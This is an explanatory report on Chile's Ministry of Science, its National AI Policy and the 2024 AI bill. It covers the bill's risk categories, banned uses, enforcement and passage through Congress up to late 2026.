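# Chile's Ministry of Science, the national AI policy and the AI bill

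## The ministry and the national AI policy

Chile's Ministry of Science, Technology, Knowledge and Innovation (MinCiencia) sets public policy on research and the technology that results from it. It has also taken the main role in shaping the country's approach to artificial intelligence. The ministry wrote the National AI Policy, a non-binding strategy for what the government intends to do about AI, which it published in 2021 and updated in 2024. It also prepared the AI bill that President Gabriel Boric sent to Congress on 7 May 2024. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would place legal duties on those who supply or use AI systems.

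### What the ministry can and cannot do

Congress created the ministry through Law 21.105, *Crea el Ministerio de Ciencia, Tecnología, Conocimiento e Innovación*, which the official gazette, the Diario Oficial, published on 13 August 2018. Under Article 3, the ministry advises the president on policies and programmes for science, technology and research-based innovation, and ensures that they fit together. Article 4 lists eighteen functions and Article 5 lists fifteen powers. The ministry may design policies and grant programmes, commission studies, sign cooperation agreements, train civil servants and write manuals of good practice for research. It may also ask state bodies and private parties for information about science and technology, but Article 5 sets no penalty for refusing.

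Neither list includes the power to inspect a company, order a product off the market or impose a fine. The law also defines the innovation the ministry promotes as experimental work done before anything goes on sale. Business innovation belongs to the Economy Ministry and its development agency, CORFO. So MinCiencia may write about hiring software, but it does not supervise the firms that sell it to Chilean employers. This helps to explain why the 2024 bill gives enforcement to the Data Protection Agency, which Congress created later that year.

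The ministry does have leverage over research funding, though it exercises it through another agency. Law 21.105 also set up the National Agency for Research and Development (ANID), a public service with its own legal personality and assets. The ministry designs the grant programmes and ANID runs them. ANID's director awards the funds on the proposal of expert committees. Anyone who owes ANID an account of how they spent a grant cannot receive further project money until they provide it. ANID has directed some of its doctoral scholarships towards AI. In a management report of the ministry's administrative arm (the Subsecretaría de Ciencia), the first minister, Andrés Couve, described the ministry's role as that of a promoter and coordinator, which is a fair reading of the statute.

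Couve, a neurobiologist, was science minister from December 2018 to March 2022 under President Sebastián Piñera and was responsible for the first AI policy. Boric's first two science ministers, Flavio Salazar (March to September 2022) and Silvia Díaz (September 2022 to March 2023), each served about six months, while the ministry carried out the plan it had inherited. The UNESCO assessment, the updated policy, the AI bill and the National Data Center Plan all date from the tenure of Aisén Etcheverry, minister from March 2023 until mid-2025. Aldo Valle took over in July 2025, when the AI bill was already before Congress. His first public engagement was about biotechnology, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile da el primer paso hacia una política pública* (2025).

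Ximena Lincolao is minister in the government of President José Antonio Kast, which took office in March 2026. According to Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026), in October she was preparing an amendment that would remove the bill's risk categories.

She can do that because an amendment to a Chilean bill may replace the whole text, which lets a new government take over its predecessor's bill without starting again. A bill begins as either a message from the president or a motion by members of Congress. In the first chamber, a committee studies it and members vote on whether to legislate on the subject at all, a step called approval in general. Members and the president then propose amendments, which the chamber settles article by article. The second chamber then goes through the same stages.

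### The first policy

The push for an AI strategy came as much from outside the ministry as from within it. In 2019 the National Innovation Council for Development, which advises the president, named five areas where Chile needed to act: talent and jobs, technological capital, social capital, modernisation of the state, and an ethical and regulatory framework. That same year, the Senate's Future Challenges Committee backed a report on the urgency of a national strategy, and Chile signed up to the AI recommendations of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. The ministry describes these events in the preamble to its policy update, the Diario Oficial's *Aprueba actualización de la “Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial”* (2025).

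MinCiencia then convened a committee of experts in 2020 and held two public consultations, one that year and another in 2021. Part of the participation took place online and part in discussion tables that people around the country organised for themselves. The government approved the result by Supreme Decree 20 of 20 September 2021. (The ministry's own timeline puts publication in 2022, but the rest of its text has 2021.)

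The policy has a ten-year horizon and three parts, which the ministry calls axes. The first, enabling factors, covers trained people, computing and network infrastructure, and data. The second, development and adoption, covers research, start-ups, and the use of AI by companies and the state. The third was called "Ethics, Legal and Regulatory Aspects, and Socioeconomic Impacts" in 2021, and the 2024 update shortened the name to governance and ethics. The policy came with an action plan that has 70 priority actions and 185 initiatives, by Radio Antillanca's count.

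It is difficult to judge from the government's own account how much the first policy achieved. The preamble to the update lists developments since 2021: the creation of CENIA, the national AI research centre; a second research group on the future of AI; the first doctorate in AI in Latin America; scholarships; 5G networks; and a project on ethical algorithms that the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez ran with money from ANID and the Inter-American Development Bank's innovation arm. Some of these plainly belong to an AI strategy, but others, especially 5G, have causes of their own, and the ministry does not try to separate what the policy brought about from what merely followed it. The same document describes the use of AI in both companies and the state as low, far from the level the policy needs, and reliable figures as scarce.

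### UNESCO's assessment

By 2023 the ministry had decided to revise the policy, and it used UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology to find out what to change. UNESCO's 193 member states had adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The methodology uses a questionnaire and consultations to help a government see how far its laws and institutions are from being able to carry out that recommendation. It covers five dimensions: legal and regulatory, social and cultural, scientific and educational, economic, and technical. The process starts with a diagnosis, followed by a national consultation and then policy recommendations.

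Chile was the first country to complete UNESCO's AI readiness assessment, according to assistant director-general Gabriela Ramos's foreword to the agency's *Chile Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2023). *RAM Methodology*, a page on the regional AI index's site, indicelatam.cl, puts the number of Latin American countries carrying it out at 14.

More than 200 people took part in workshops in six regions, and more than 100 experts joined online. They discussed the future of AI under six headings: work, democracy, government, regulation, the environment, and the relation between people and machines in health, education and security. Participants worried about surveillance, opaque systems and lost jobs, but were hopeful about productivity and better use of resources. They had a professional or civic interest in the subject, so their views indicate what the Chilean AI community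 thought in 2023 but are a poor guide to public opinion.

The diagnosis itself was mixed. Chile did well on connectivity and on digital government, where it ranked 36th of 193 countries for online services. UNESCO, announcing the report, also pointed to venture capital for Chilean AI start-ups, which it estimated at 4 million dollars in 2018 and 91 million in 2020. The weaknesses were more varied:

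- High-speed fixed internet reached 70 percent in urban areas and 10 percent in rural ones in 2022.
- Among young people studying science or mathematics, 38 percent of men hoped to be working in a technical profession at 30, against 23 percent of women.
- Public spending on research and development stood at 0.34 percent of GDP in 2020, low by OECD standards.
- Data centres and computing power lagged behind the country's networks.
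- The law on personal data was out of date, and Chile had no rules on how the state should buy AI systems or on redress for people whom such systems harm.

UNESCO's first recommendation was that Congress speed up the pending laws on data protection and cybersecurity. Congress approved the cybersecurity law in December 2023 and the data protection law in 2024. UNESCO also proposed ethical standards for public purchasing, AI strategies for municipalities, an early check on whether the policy's measures were being carried out, and regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test systems under supervision.

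The ministry helped produce this assessment of its own policy, so the report is not an outside audit. A consultancy, Foresight, drafted the report and ran the process, while the ministry coordinated the regional workshops and supplied much of the information. The report still includes unflattering findings, most of which rest on published statistics. But because of the ministry's involvement, the report's praise for Chile as a pioneer carries less weight than its list of gaps.

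### The 2024 update

According to UNESCO, Etcheverry said the assessment had been key to finding the gaps in governance, and the revision dealt almost entirely with that part of the policy. From January to March 2024 the ministry ran an online consultation on its draft of the third axis, and 640 people answered. Support for the proposals ranged from 78.3 to 91.7 percent, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con más de 100 acciones comprometidas para 2026, ministra de Ciencia presenta* (2024). Support was high, but the respondents were a small, self-selected group reacting to a text already written. The ministry also drew on a Senate working group and an expert committee. The committee included the directors of ANID and CENIA (Gobierno de Chile, *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, 2024), two bodies that stand to gain from a larger public effort in AI.

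The new third part has ten themes. Five were added: international coordination, the environment and the climate crisis, inclusion and non-discrimination, children and adolescents, and culture and heritage. The others are regulation and institutions, gender equality, the effects on work, intellectual property, and a secure digital environment, which covers cybersecurity and disinformation. The ministry sets a few objectives and lines of action for each theme. On work, for instance, it proposes to forecast which occupations will change, build tools that suggest retraining routes to workers, and review labour law for gaps that automation creates. On the environment, it proposes using AI to monitor ecosystems and developing a way to assess how data centres affect them.

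Nearly every objective begins with a verb such as promote, encourage or foster. These verbs suit a ministry with the powers described above, but they make failure hard to detect. The research objective is unusually concrete, calling for AI research and development at or above the OECD average. A footnote gives the OECD figure for research and development in 2020 as 2.74 and Chile's as 0.33, but the decree provides no money to close the gap. The most consequential theme was regulation, where the ministry undertook to promote a comprehensive legal framework for AI. The bill followed within days of the policy's launch in May 2024.

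The decree approving the update is dated 11 April 2024 but did not appear in the gazette until 28 January 2025. The published text still refers to an action plan that the government will draw up, although Etcheverry had presented the plan eight months earlier.

### The action plan, and one measure followed through

That plan assigns 177 measures to 14 ministries, which are to review progress every six months. A hundred of the measures had a 2026 deadline, and the ministries responsible had committed to finishing these under Boric. According to Radio Nuevo Mundo, the Education Ministry would bring AI into the curriculum from preschool onwards, the Economy Ministry would offer courses to small firms, and the Health Ministry would set ethical rules for publishing medical databases. MinCiencia itself would survey the country's AI infrastructure and fund research on using AI to save energy.

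The policy gives fourteen ministries named tasks and dates, which is a real advance on a statement of principles. But the examples are mostly things an official can mark as done, such as a course, a survey or a set of guidelines. A course for small firms counts as delivered even if no firm changes how it works. The baseline for AI adoption is also uncertain. At the launch, Etcheverry cited adoption rates of 24 percent among microenterprises, 30 percent among small and medium-sized firms and 35 percent among large ones, but according to the policy she was presenting, there were few reliable data on adoption.

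The National Data Center Plan, which MinCiencia published in December 2024, grew out of UNESCO's assessment and the updated AI policy. The assessment had counted 15 data centres in Chile and advised the government to attract investment in computing while opening a discussion of its environmental effects. The updated policy took up both points, calling for private and public investment in high-performance computing, renewable energy in the supporting infrastructure, and a way to understand and prevent environmental damage.

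The ministry could produce the plan by itself, but it can only coordinate and persuade on construction, because companies decide whether to build and a service under a different ministry issues environmental permits. New data centres would also not necessarily meet the need that the policy identified. According to the update, Chile is short of sovereign high-performance computing for AI, meaning capacity that the country controls and its researchers can use. A commercial data centre near Santiago that serves cloud customers across the continent adds to investment and electricity demand but may do nothing for a Chilean laboratory. It has not yet been shown whether the plan has changed what companies build or where they build it.

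The change of government in March 2026 put the rest of the action plan in doubt. The policy's decree keeps it in force until 2031 unless another decree ends it sooner. In practice, though, the policy depends on ministers wanting to keep reporting progress against it, and the Kast government has been setting its own direction. Arriaza (2026), in *Ministerio de Ciencia fija seis ejes para 2026-2030*, reported in August that the ministry had fixed six priorities for the presidential term and was preparing a new AI bill. Lincolao's stated aim was for Chile to create with AI and not merely consume it, much as Etcheverry had said two years earlier.

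In November the ministry signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT. In Puranoticia's *Ministra Lincolao defiende acuerdo con OpenAI* (2026), Lincolao said its purpose was to put together a solid strategy for modernising what Chile has. Critics asked whether the agreement would give the company citizens' personal data, which she denied. CNN Chile's *Tras tensiones en el Ministerio de Ciencia* (2026) reported the dispute together with complaints about her management of the ministry. Lincolao is probably not treating the 2024 policy as her working document, since she is looking to a new partner for a strategy, but she has continued its emphasis on adoption and skills. The fate of its individual measures is still open.

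### Guidance that already applies to public bodies

While the AI bill is pending, the state has some guidance for its own use of AI. This guidance matters because more than 100 public services were already using AI by May 2024, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo.

The most general instrument is a December 2023 circular that tells officials what the government expects of them on the responsible use of AI in the public sector. Law 21.105 gives MinCiencia no authority to discipline another ministry that ignores the circular, so enforcement depends on each body's own chain of command. The ordinary law on personal data and administrative procedure still applies to officials, whatever tool they use.

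ChileCompra, the state's purchasing agency, works through contracts instead. It has issued standard tender terms for data science and AI projects, which public bodies can choose to adopt. Once adopted, the terms bind both the buyer and the winning supplier, which makes them the firmest of the AI-specific instruments. They do not cover systems that an agency builds in-house or AI features included in ordinary office software. The 2024 policy still lists ethical and transparency requirements in public purchasing as a measure to be put in place, which suggests that the ministry did not regard the template as a general rule.

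The third source of guidance is the Transparency Council, the autonomous body that oversees Chile's freedom of information law. In 2024 it issued recommendations on algorithmic transparency, encouraging public bodies to publish which automated systems they use and how those systems affect people. The recommendations are voluntary, but the information law behind them is binding, and a citizen who is refused documents about an algorithm can take the case to the Council.

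Very little is known about compliance. The ministry mentions the circular once in the text published in the Diario Oficial, in its list of achievements since 2021, and does not say how many bodies follow it. Counting them would require a register of the systems in use, and none of the three instruments obliges agencies to declare theirs.

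## How the AI bill sorts and controls AI systems

The AI bill of 7 May 2024 would impose greater duties for riskier uses of AI, on private companies as well as public bodies. The Chamber of Deputies later amended the text and the Kast government plans to replace it, but the 2024 version is the best record of what MinCiencia wanted to regulate.

### From permits to duties

A year earlier, a group of deputies had introduced a stricter motion, Lagomarsino's *Proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2023). It would have barred anyone from developing, selling, distributing or using an AI system in Chile without permission from a new National AI Commission. The commission would have had 60 days to approve an application, reject it or return it with comments. If it returned the application, the applicant would have had 30 days to reply and the commission another 30 to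 decide. Certificates would have lasted five years, and any substantial change to a system would have required a new application.

The motion classed eleven uses of AI as high-risk, including hiring. A tool that records video interviews with job applicants and ranks them, for example, would have needed a risk management plan, a check for biased data, automatic logs and a button to switch it off before it could be approved. The developer, the seller and every employer who used it would have had to apply for approval.

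This probably would not have worked. The motion's definition of AI included statistical methods and optimisation, and it counted anyone who used an AI system as a user. Read literally, it would have required a student to get a permit from an unpaid panel under the science minister before using a chatbot.

The government presented its own bill in Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Proyecto de ley de inteligencia artificial* (2024). In the accompanying message, the president mentions the motion as background but does not discuss permits, so the reason for dropping them must partly be inferred. The president does explain that, because the technology changes quickly, the government wanted broad and simple standards in the law, with regulations supplying the detail and industry and users playing a leading part in managing risk. Prior authorisation of every system fits badly with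 that approach. Under the bill, operators would apply the rules themselves, and an authority would act afterwards if they got it wrong.

The resulting text has 31 permanent articles and four transitional ones, although the message counts only three of the latter.

### Who and what the bill covers

The bill takes its definition of AI from the OECD. An AI system is a machine-based system that, for explicit or implicit objectives, infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, which may influence physical or virtual environments. Systems may vary in autonomy and in how much they adapt after deployment. This definition describes what a system does, regardless of technique. The motion instead listed methods, and a new technique could have made that list obsolete.

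The duties fall on operators, a group made up of providers, who develop a system to put it on the market or into service; deployers, who use one for non-private purposes; and importers, distributors and authorised representatives. State bodies count as providers and deployers too. The bill covers a foreign provider or deployer when someone uses the system's output in Chile. An American company would have duties if a Chilean employer relied on its software's rankings, even if the software ran on servers in Virginia. The bill does not require the company to name a representative in Chile, whereas the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to name one in the EU.

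Three kinds of system or activity are exempt:

- AI developed and used for national defence, which the Defence Ministry would identify in a confidential list.
- Research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, provided it respects fundamental rights. Tests in real conditions do not qualify.
- Free and open-source components, unless a provider sells them or puts them into service as part of a high-risk system.

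Researchers and open-source developers would remain liable for damage they cause.

### The seven banned uses

Article 5 creates four categories: unacceptable risk, high risk, limited risk and no evident risk. Article 6 fills the first with seven banned uses:

- **Subliminal manipulation.** Techniques that people cannot perceive and that lead them to harm their own physical or mental health. Authorised therapeutic systems are exempt if the person gives specific, informed and express consent.
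- **Exploiting vulnerability.** Using someone's age, disability, personality or social situation to change their behaviour substantially or limit their will, with actual or potential harm. This ban also covers systems that damage a person's honour, integrity or free sexual development, especially a child's.
- **Biometric categorisation.** Sorting people by sensitive personal data, or by guesses about it, in a way that leads to harmful or unjustified discriminatory treatment. The therapeutic exemption applies here as well.
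- **General social scoring.** Rating people by their social behaviour, economic position or personality, with the same kind of result.
- **Live biometric identification.** Identifying people remotely and in real time from video of places open to the public. Police and prosecutors are exempt.
- **Face scraping.** Building facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras.
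- **Reading emotions.** Inferring people's emotions in criminal law enforcement and procedure, border control, workplaces and educational centres.

The exemption for police and prosecutors greatly weakens the fifth ban. They could use live identification to protect against threats to public security and to prevent, investigate, detect or punish *crímenes* and *simples delitos*, which together cover all offences in Chilean law except the most minor class. The use must be lawful, but the bill itself does not require a judge's order. The 2023 motion did, and it allowed only the two national police forces to use the exception. The EU AI Act's exemption is narrower still. It permits live identification for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or the suspect in a listed serious crime, and normally requires prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. The Chilean ban would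 mostly restrict private users, such as a shopping centre that wanted to recognise people as they walked in.

The ban also does not cover searches of recorded video after the event, which the motion had included. But the Chilean text is stricter than the EU's on emotion recognition. The EU bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical and safety reasons, but treats its use by police and border officials as high-risk.

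If the interview tool began to score applicants on how nervous or enthusiastic they looked, it would fall under the seventh ban. The ban has no exceptions, so the employer could not avoid it by obtaining consent or using better data. The drafting has one weak point, because the ban applies "in workplaces" and an employer could argue that an applicant answering questions from home is not in one. That reading would defeat the ban's obvious purpose of protecting people from their employers' guesses about their feelings.

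### High-risk systems

If the tool did not read emotions, it might still be high-risk, but the bill does not settle this. Under the general test in Article 7, a system is high-risk if it poses a significant risk of harm to health, safety, constitutional rights, the environment or consumers' rights. Significance depends on how severe, intense, likely and lasting the harm would be, and on whether it can affect one person or many. But the detailed duties apply only to systems on a list, which Article 30 leaves to a MinCiencia regulation. Both the 2023 motion and the EU AI Act list hiring in the law itself.

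An AI Technical Advisory Council would propose the list and update it at least every two years. The science minister would chair the council. Eight members would represent ministries and other state bodies, including the Data Protection Agency. The minister would appoint the other seven for two years: three academics, two people from the technology industry and two from civil society. None would receive payment. The council would only advise, so a minister could shorten its list or add to it.

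This arrangement lets the government respond to a new use of AI without going back to Congress. But an employer reading the statute could not tell whether the interview tool was high-risk, and the reach of the law's main duties would depend on who was minister. The law would take effect on the first working day of the year after its publication, but the ministry would have 12 months to issue the regulation. If the gazette published the law in December, it would be in force for most of a year before the ministry had to issue the list. A transitional article seems intended to delay the rules until the regulation exists, but it refers to Article 25, which sets the fines.

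Suppose the ministry did list hiring. Article 8 would then impose seven requirements on the tool:

- A risk management process that runs through the system's whole life, with regular reviews and a plan for failures.
- Data governance suited to the system's purpose, as far as that is technically possible.
- Intelligible technical documentation showing that the system follows the rules.
- The ability to log information and security events while it runs.
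- Enough transparency for the employer and the applicants to have a reasonable understanding of how it works.
- A design that technically trained people can supervise.
- Adequate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The regulation could set lighter standards for smaller companies. If the tool failed to meet the requirements, Article 9 would oblige the operator to switch it off, withdraw it from the market or recall it at once. Under Article 10, deployers would have to set up and document a system for monitoring its performance after sale.

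The bill does not make clear who must meet these requirements. Most of Article 8 describes how a system must be designed without saying which operator is responsible. The EU AI Act gives providers and deployers separate duties, so the company that builds a hiring tool handles its design and documentation, while the employer follows the instructions and provides human oversight. Article 10 of the Chilean bill makes the deployer responsible for post-sale monitoring, which in the EU is mainly the provider's job. But it also requires the monitoring system to collect data from deployers, as if the drafters had a provider in mind. A small employer that bought the interview tool could be responsible for a monitoring system that only the developer can build.

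The bill also doesn't require providers to do anything before putting a system on sale. In the EU, providers of high-risk systems must first complete a conformity assessment, which they can often carry out themselves, and register most of these systems in a database. The 2023 motion also proposed a public register. Without one, the Chilean authority would learn which high-risk systems were in use only through complaints or its own investigations.

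### Disclosure, and everything else

A chatbot that answers applicants' questions about the job would probably be a limited-risk system, meaning that its interaction with people carries some risk of manipulation, deception or error, but not a significant risk. The ministry's regulation would list these systems too. Providers and deployers would have to endeavour to ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious from the context. The Spanish verb is *procurar*, to endeavour, which gives a company some room to claim that it tried. Systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime would be exempt from this duty, except those the public uses to report offences.

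All other systems, such as a spam filter in the recruiter's inbox, fall under "no evident risk", where the bill sets no specific duties. Article 4 still binds all operators to eight general principles, including human oversight, privacy, non-discrimination and environmental well-being. However, the bill does not list breaking a principle as a punishable infringement, so for most AI systems the principles would mainly guide officials and judges.

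Because the bill classifies AI systems by their use, it has another gap compared with the EU's AI Act. The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, the large models that underlie products such as ChatGPT. Developers must document these models and, for the most capable ones, assess and reduce serious risks. The Chilean bill has no equivalent, so a general-purpose model would be subject to duties only through the systems people build with it.

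Two provisions are meant to help developers. State bodies could open regulatory sandboxes of the kind UNESCO had proposed, where companies could test systems for a limited time before release under an agreed plan. A company that kept to the plan and followed official guidance in good faith would pay no administrative fines, but it would still have to compensate anyone it harmed. If a significant risk appeared, the company would have to reduce it immediately, and the supervising body could stop the test. Smaller firms would get priority access to the sandboxes. The last article would add a copyright exception allowing people to copy lawfully published works for statistical analysis of large bodies of text, sound or images without paying or asking the owner. The message connects this exception with training AI systems. It would not cover disguised exploitation of the works.

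### From complaint to fine

The bill makes the Data Protection Agency its enforcer on the grounds that every AI system runs on data. That argument works well for hiring systems but less well for a system that controls part of the electricity grid, where the danger has little to do with personal information.

An applicant who thought the interview tool had marked her down for her accent could start in two ways. One would be to report a serious incident, a term that covers violations of fundamental rights as well as deaths, serious injuries and failures of critical infrastructure. The Agency would pass the report to the operator, who would have to notify the people affected within 72 hours of the provider or deployer learning of the incident. Operators would have no duty to report incidents to the Agency themselves, whereas the 2023 motion and the EU AI Act both include a reporting duty.

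Her other option is to file a complaint, which can lead to a penalty. The Agency, which could also open a case on its own initiative, would appoint an official to run the case and send the operator written charges. The operator would have 15 working days to answer. If important facts were in dispute, the Agency could allow ten days for evidence. It could demand documents and summon the operator's managers and staff. It would have to give reasons for its decision and complete the whole procedure within six months.

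Fines are set in UTM, a unit that Chile adjusts every month for inflation. The UTM stood at 72,440 pesos and the dollar at 1,001.17 pesos on 17 November 2026, according to BioBioChile's *Ley de Protección de Datos vuelve a aplazar su entrada en vigencia* (2026), which gives these ceilings:

| Infringement | UTM | Pesos | US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: failing to disclose a limited-risk system | 5,000 | 362 million | 362,000 |
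| Serious: breaking the high-risk rules of Article 8 | 10,000 | 724 million | 724,000 |
| Very serious: putting a banned system into service or using it | 20,000 | 1.45 billion | 1.45 million |

When setting a fine, the Agency would consider how long the breach lasted, how many people it affected, the operator's size and sales, and whether the operator cooperated and tried to repair the harm. The 2023 motion proposed a flat fine of 200 UTM, or about US$14,500, for most breaches, and prison for developing, selling or using a banned system. The bill drops prison and sets a maximum fine a hundred times larger, US$1.45 million, which is still a small sum for a multinational. The EU's maximum for banned practices is 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

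The list of infringements sets fines for breaching Articles 6, 8 and 11, but not for breaching Article 9 on withdrawing a faulty system, Article 10 on monitoring or Article 13 on warning the people affected. An operator that ignored those duties could escape a fine unless it also broke one of the listed rules.

Either side would have 15 days to challenge the Agency's decision before the Court of Appeals where the challenger lives or has its seat. If the decision threatened irreparable damage, the court could suspend it. The court could also confirm, change or cancel the fine. The case could then go to the Supreme Court.

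Congress had to ask the Supreme Court about this part because it affects the work of the courts. In its opinion of 21 June 2024, the Poder Judicial's *Informe de proyecto de ley que “Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial”* (2024), the court found the appeal procedure broadly in line with the model it recommends for disputes with the administration. Chile has about 100 such procedures, each with its own rules, and the judges would like fewer. They suggested three main changes:

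- The challenger should be able to choose between the court where the authority issued the decision and the court where it took effect.
- A challenger should have the chance to correct a defective filing before the court rejects it.
- The bill should specify what kind of appeal to the Supreme Court it means. The judges' own preference is for cassation, a review limited to errors of law and procedure.

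The opinion deals with how cases would reach the courts. It does not assess the risk categories or the choice of enforcer.

Fines do not compensate the applicant. To seek damages, she would have to bring a separate civil claim under Article 28, in which she could also ask a judge to stop the harmful conduct, order measures to prevent a repetition and make the operator publish the judgment in a newspaper. The claim would follow the summary procedure, a faster track that the Supreme Court supported. The message describes the liability as based on fault, and the judges also read the article as assuming that the ordinary conditions of civil liability apply. The applicant would therefore probably have to prove what went wrong inside a system she cannot inspect, although the logs and documentation that Article 8 requires might help if she could obtain them.

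### An enforcer that does not yet operate

All of this depends on an agency that Congress created in a different law, Diario Oficial's *Ley Núm. 21.719* (2024), which rewrites almost all of Chile's 1999 data protection law. The 1999 law had neither a supervisory authority nor administrative penalties. According to *Los avances que traerá la nueva ley de protección de datos personales* (2025), a leaflet from the national cybersecurity agency (ANCI), fines under the new law can also reach 20,000 UTM.

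The law matters for the interview tool whether or not the AI bill passes. According to Recording Law's *Chile Data Privacy Laws* (2026), it creates a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. Advantage Austria's *Ley 21.719 Proteccion de Datos Personales*, a briefing from the Austrian trade promotion office, describes the law as close to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under the GDPR, the right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, with exceptions for contracts, consent and cases that a law authorises. If Chilean courts read the Chilean law the same way, an employer who let the tool reject people would need to fit one of the exceptions unless a recruiter really weighed each ranking before deciding.

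Applicants cannot rely on that right yet. The law was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, but on 1 September the government asked Congress to postpone it by a year. Carey's *Government submits bill postponing by one year the entry into force* (2026), a note from a Chilean law firm, says more time was needed to introduce the new rules and set up the Agency. Congress chose 15 October 2027. El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) reported on 19 November that the postponement was ready to become law. It still had to be published in the gazette before 1 December to replace the old date, so the law will very probably, but not certainly, take effect in October 2027. The delay does not change the duties, as Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026) explained.

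The Agency is not operating either. In May 2026 the Senate rejected the president's three candidates for its governing council, according to Advantage Austria, and in mid-November 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026) listed the missing Agency among the reasons for the delay. The postponement bill provides for the early appointment of councillors, and during its passage through the Senate it also raised their number from three to five, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto que posterga hasta octubre de 2027* (2026). The president nominates them and two-thirds of the Senate must agree, so a minority of senators can keep the council empty. On 21 November, El Mostrador's column *Ley de Datos Personales* (2026) argued that the extra ten and a half months make sense only if the government uses them to appoint the council, open the Agency and publish its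 guidance on time. If Congress passed the AI bill before the Agency opens, nobody would be in place to receive the job applicant's complaint.

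## The bill in Congress and the government's change of course

The AI bill spent about a year and a half in the Chamber of Deputies, which removed two-fifths of its articles before sending it to the Senate. By the time senators took it up, the Kast government was in office and wanted a different law.

### Passage through the Chamber

The Chamber's Future Committee was already studying the 2023 motion when the government's bill arrived in May 2024. The government merged the two, and the committee used the government's text as its base, so the motion's permit system went no further. According to the Ministry of Science's handover report, *Traspaso de Gobierno 2022-2026*, the merger was meant to keep two similar bills from competing.

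The committee also carried over its 24 hearings on the motion and held 17 on the government's bill, for a total of 41. *Ley de inteligencia artificial* (Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, 2025), a study for the Catholic University's public policy centre, counts more than 35 speakers in 2023 and 2024.

The Future Committee unanimously approved the bill in general and issued its report in May 2025. The government's costing listed only one expense, a new head of department in the ministry's administrative arm, and members of the Finance Committee suspected that it left out other costs. They recommended rejecting the transitional article that covered the post, the only provision before them.

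The full Chamber then approved the bill in general by 63 votes to 47, with 6 abstentions. The handover report dates this vote to May 2025 in its text and to 4 August 2025 in a footnote. August is much more likely, because the bill had passed only its committee by the time of a June meeting recorded in the Santiago Chamber of Commerce's *Minuta Comite de Apoyo legislativo junio 2025* (2025). The majority was thin, since the 63 deputies in favor were about 40 percent of the Chamber's 155 members.

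The bill went back to the Future Committee, which finished working through more than 100 amendments on 6 October 2025. Amunátegui and colleagues count five rounds of government amendments, while the ministry lists three groups before the general vote and four after it. In the final debate, deputies asked for separate votes on particular provisions, and the chamber rejected some of them. The rest of the bill went to the Senate.

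### What the Chamber removed

By December 2025 the bill had shrunk from ten titles to six and from 31 permanent articles to 18. (Amunátegui and colleagues put the original number of permanent articles at 32.) Only one of its four transitional articles remained. The bill still contained definitions, principles, the risk classification, support for innovation, a confidentiality rule and penalties.

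The main institutional loss was the AI Technical Advisory Council. Without it, it is unclear who would draw up the list of high-risk systems. If the rest of the original mechanism survives, MinCiencia would write the list without outside advisers. A Senate summary in CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* mentions stricter duties for systems used in education, employment, health and public order. The bill itself may now name these fields, or the summary may describe what senators expect the list to contain.

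The government itself removed the article on the new department head, citing austerity and a wish to keep the debate on the substance of the bill. But the government, which had sponsored the bill, evidently thought that the deputies cut too much in the floor votes. In its handover report, the Boric ministry based its recommendations on the Future Committee's version and expressly set aside the one that the Chamber had sent to the Senate.

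### The objections from industry and public bodies

Companies mostly complained that the bill was too broad. Amazon told the committee that the bill's definitions of unacceptable and high risk were too wide and that it could contradict existing laws. The Latin American Internet Association (ALAI), which represents internet companies, expected the bill to create a heavy administrative load and legal uncertainty, especially through its risk categories and civil liability rules.

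These companies, which would have to pay for compliance, unsurprisingly opposed the bill. The Transparency Council, which has no commercial stake, also warned of overlap with existing law and of regulating too much or too early. It said the bill's requirements for transparency and explanation had too little detail to apply in practice. Other speakers pointed out that the drafters had borrowed European terms with no equivalent in Chilean law, and had defined "emotion recognition system" but never used the term again.

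The ministry under Boric replied that the way to avoid overregulation is to make duties rise with risk. When it launched the bill, it contrasted an algorithm designed to influence emotions with one that recommends music, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Con enfoque basado en riesgos, gobierno presenta proyecto de ley* (2024). A music service would have almost no duties under the bill. The ministry also argued that clear rules attract serious investors, who otherwise face legal and reputational risks they cannot estimate, and that following European and UNESCO standards would help Chilean companies sell abroad.

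The first of these replies is the best. The argument about certainty is weaker, because companies cannot plan around a list of high-risk systems that does not exist. The export argument is weaker still, because a Chilean company selling a hiring tool in Europe has to meet the EU's requirements whatever Chilean law says.

Another objection was that the bill gave the Data Protection Agency broad new powers without clearly increasing its budget. The government's costing supports this, since the only post it funded was in the ministry. Deleting that post satisfied the Finance Committee but gave the agency no additional resources.

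Civil society groups, by contrast, were worried about ethical gaps in the bill, according to the ministry's report. Derechos Digitales, a digital rights organisation in Santiago, has campaigned for years against facial recognition in public places. The bill's ban on live biometric identification would address only part of that concern, since police and prosecutors are exempt.

### The Catholic University's case against a general law

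The most developed argument against the bill is a study by Carlos Amunátegui and colleagues. Amunátegui, a law professor, had already criticised the text before the Chamber, so the study comes from a participant in the dispute. He and his colleagues accept that AI can harm people but object to dealing with it in a single law.

The argument starts from the fact that AI is a general-purpose technology whose dangers depend on where people use it. A chatbot that answers a shop's customers raises consumer law questions, while one that assists in surgery raises medical liability questions. Banks, hospitals and transport companies already have their own rules and supervisors. On this view, adding a general AI law would create contradictions and disputes over which authority is in charge, without solving any industry's particular problem. By the same reasoning, it would be like a framework law for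 electricity or mathematics.

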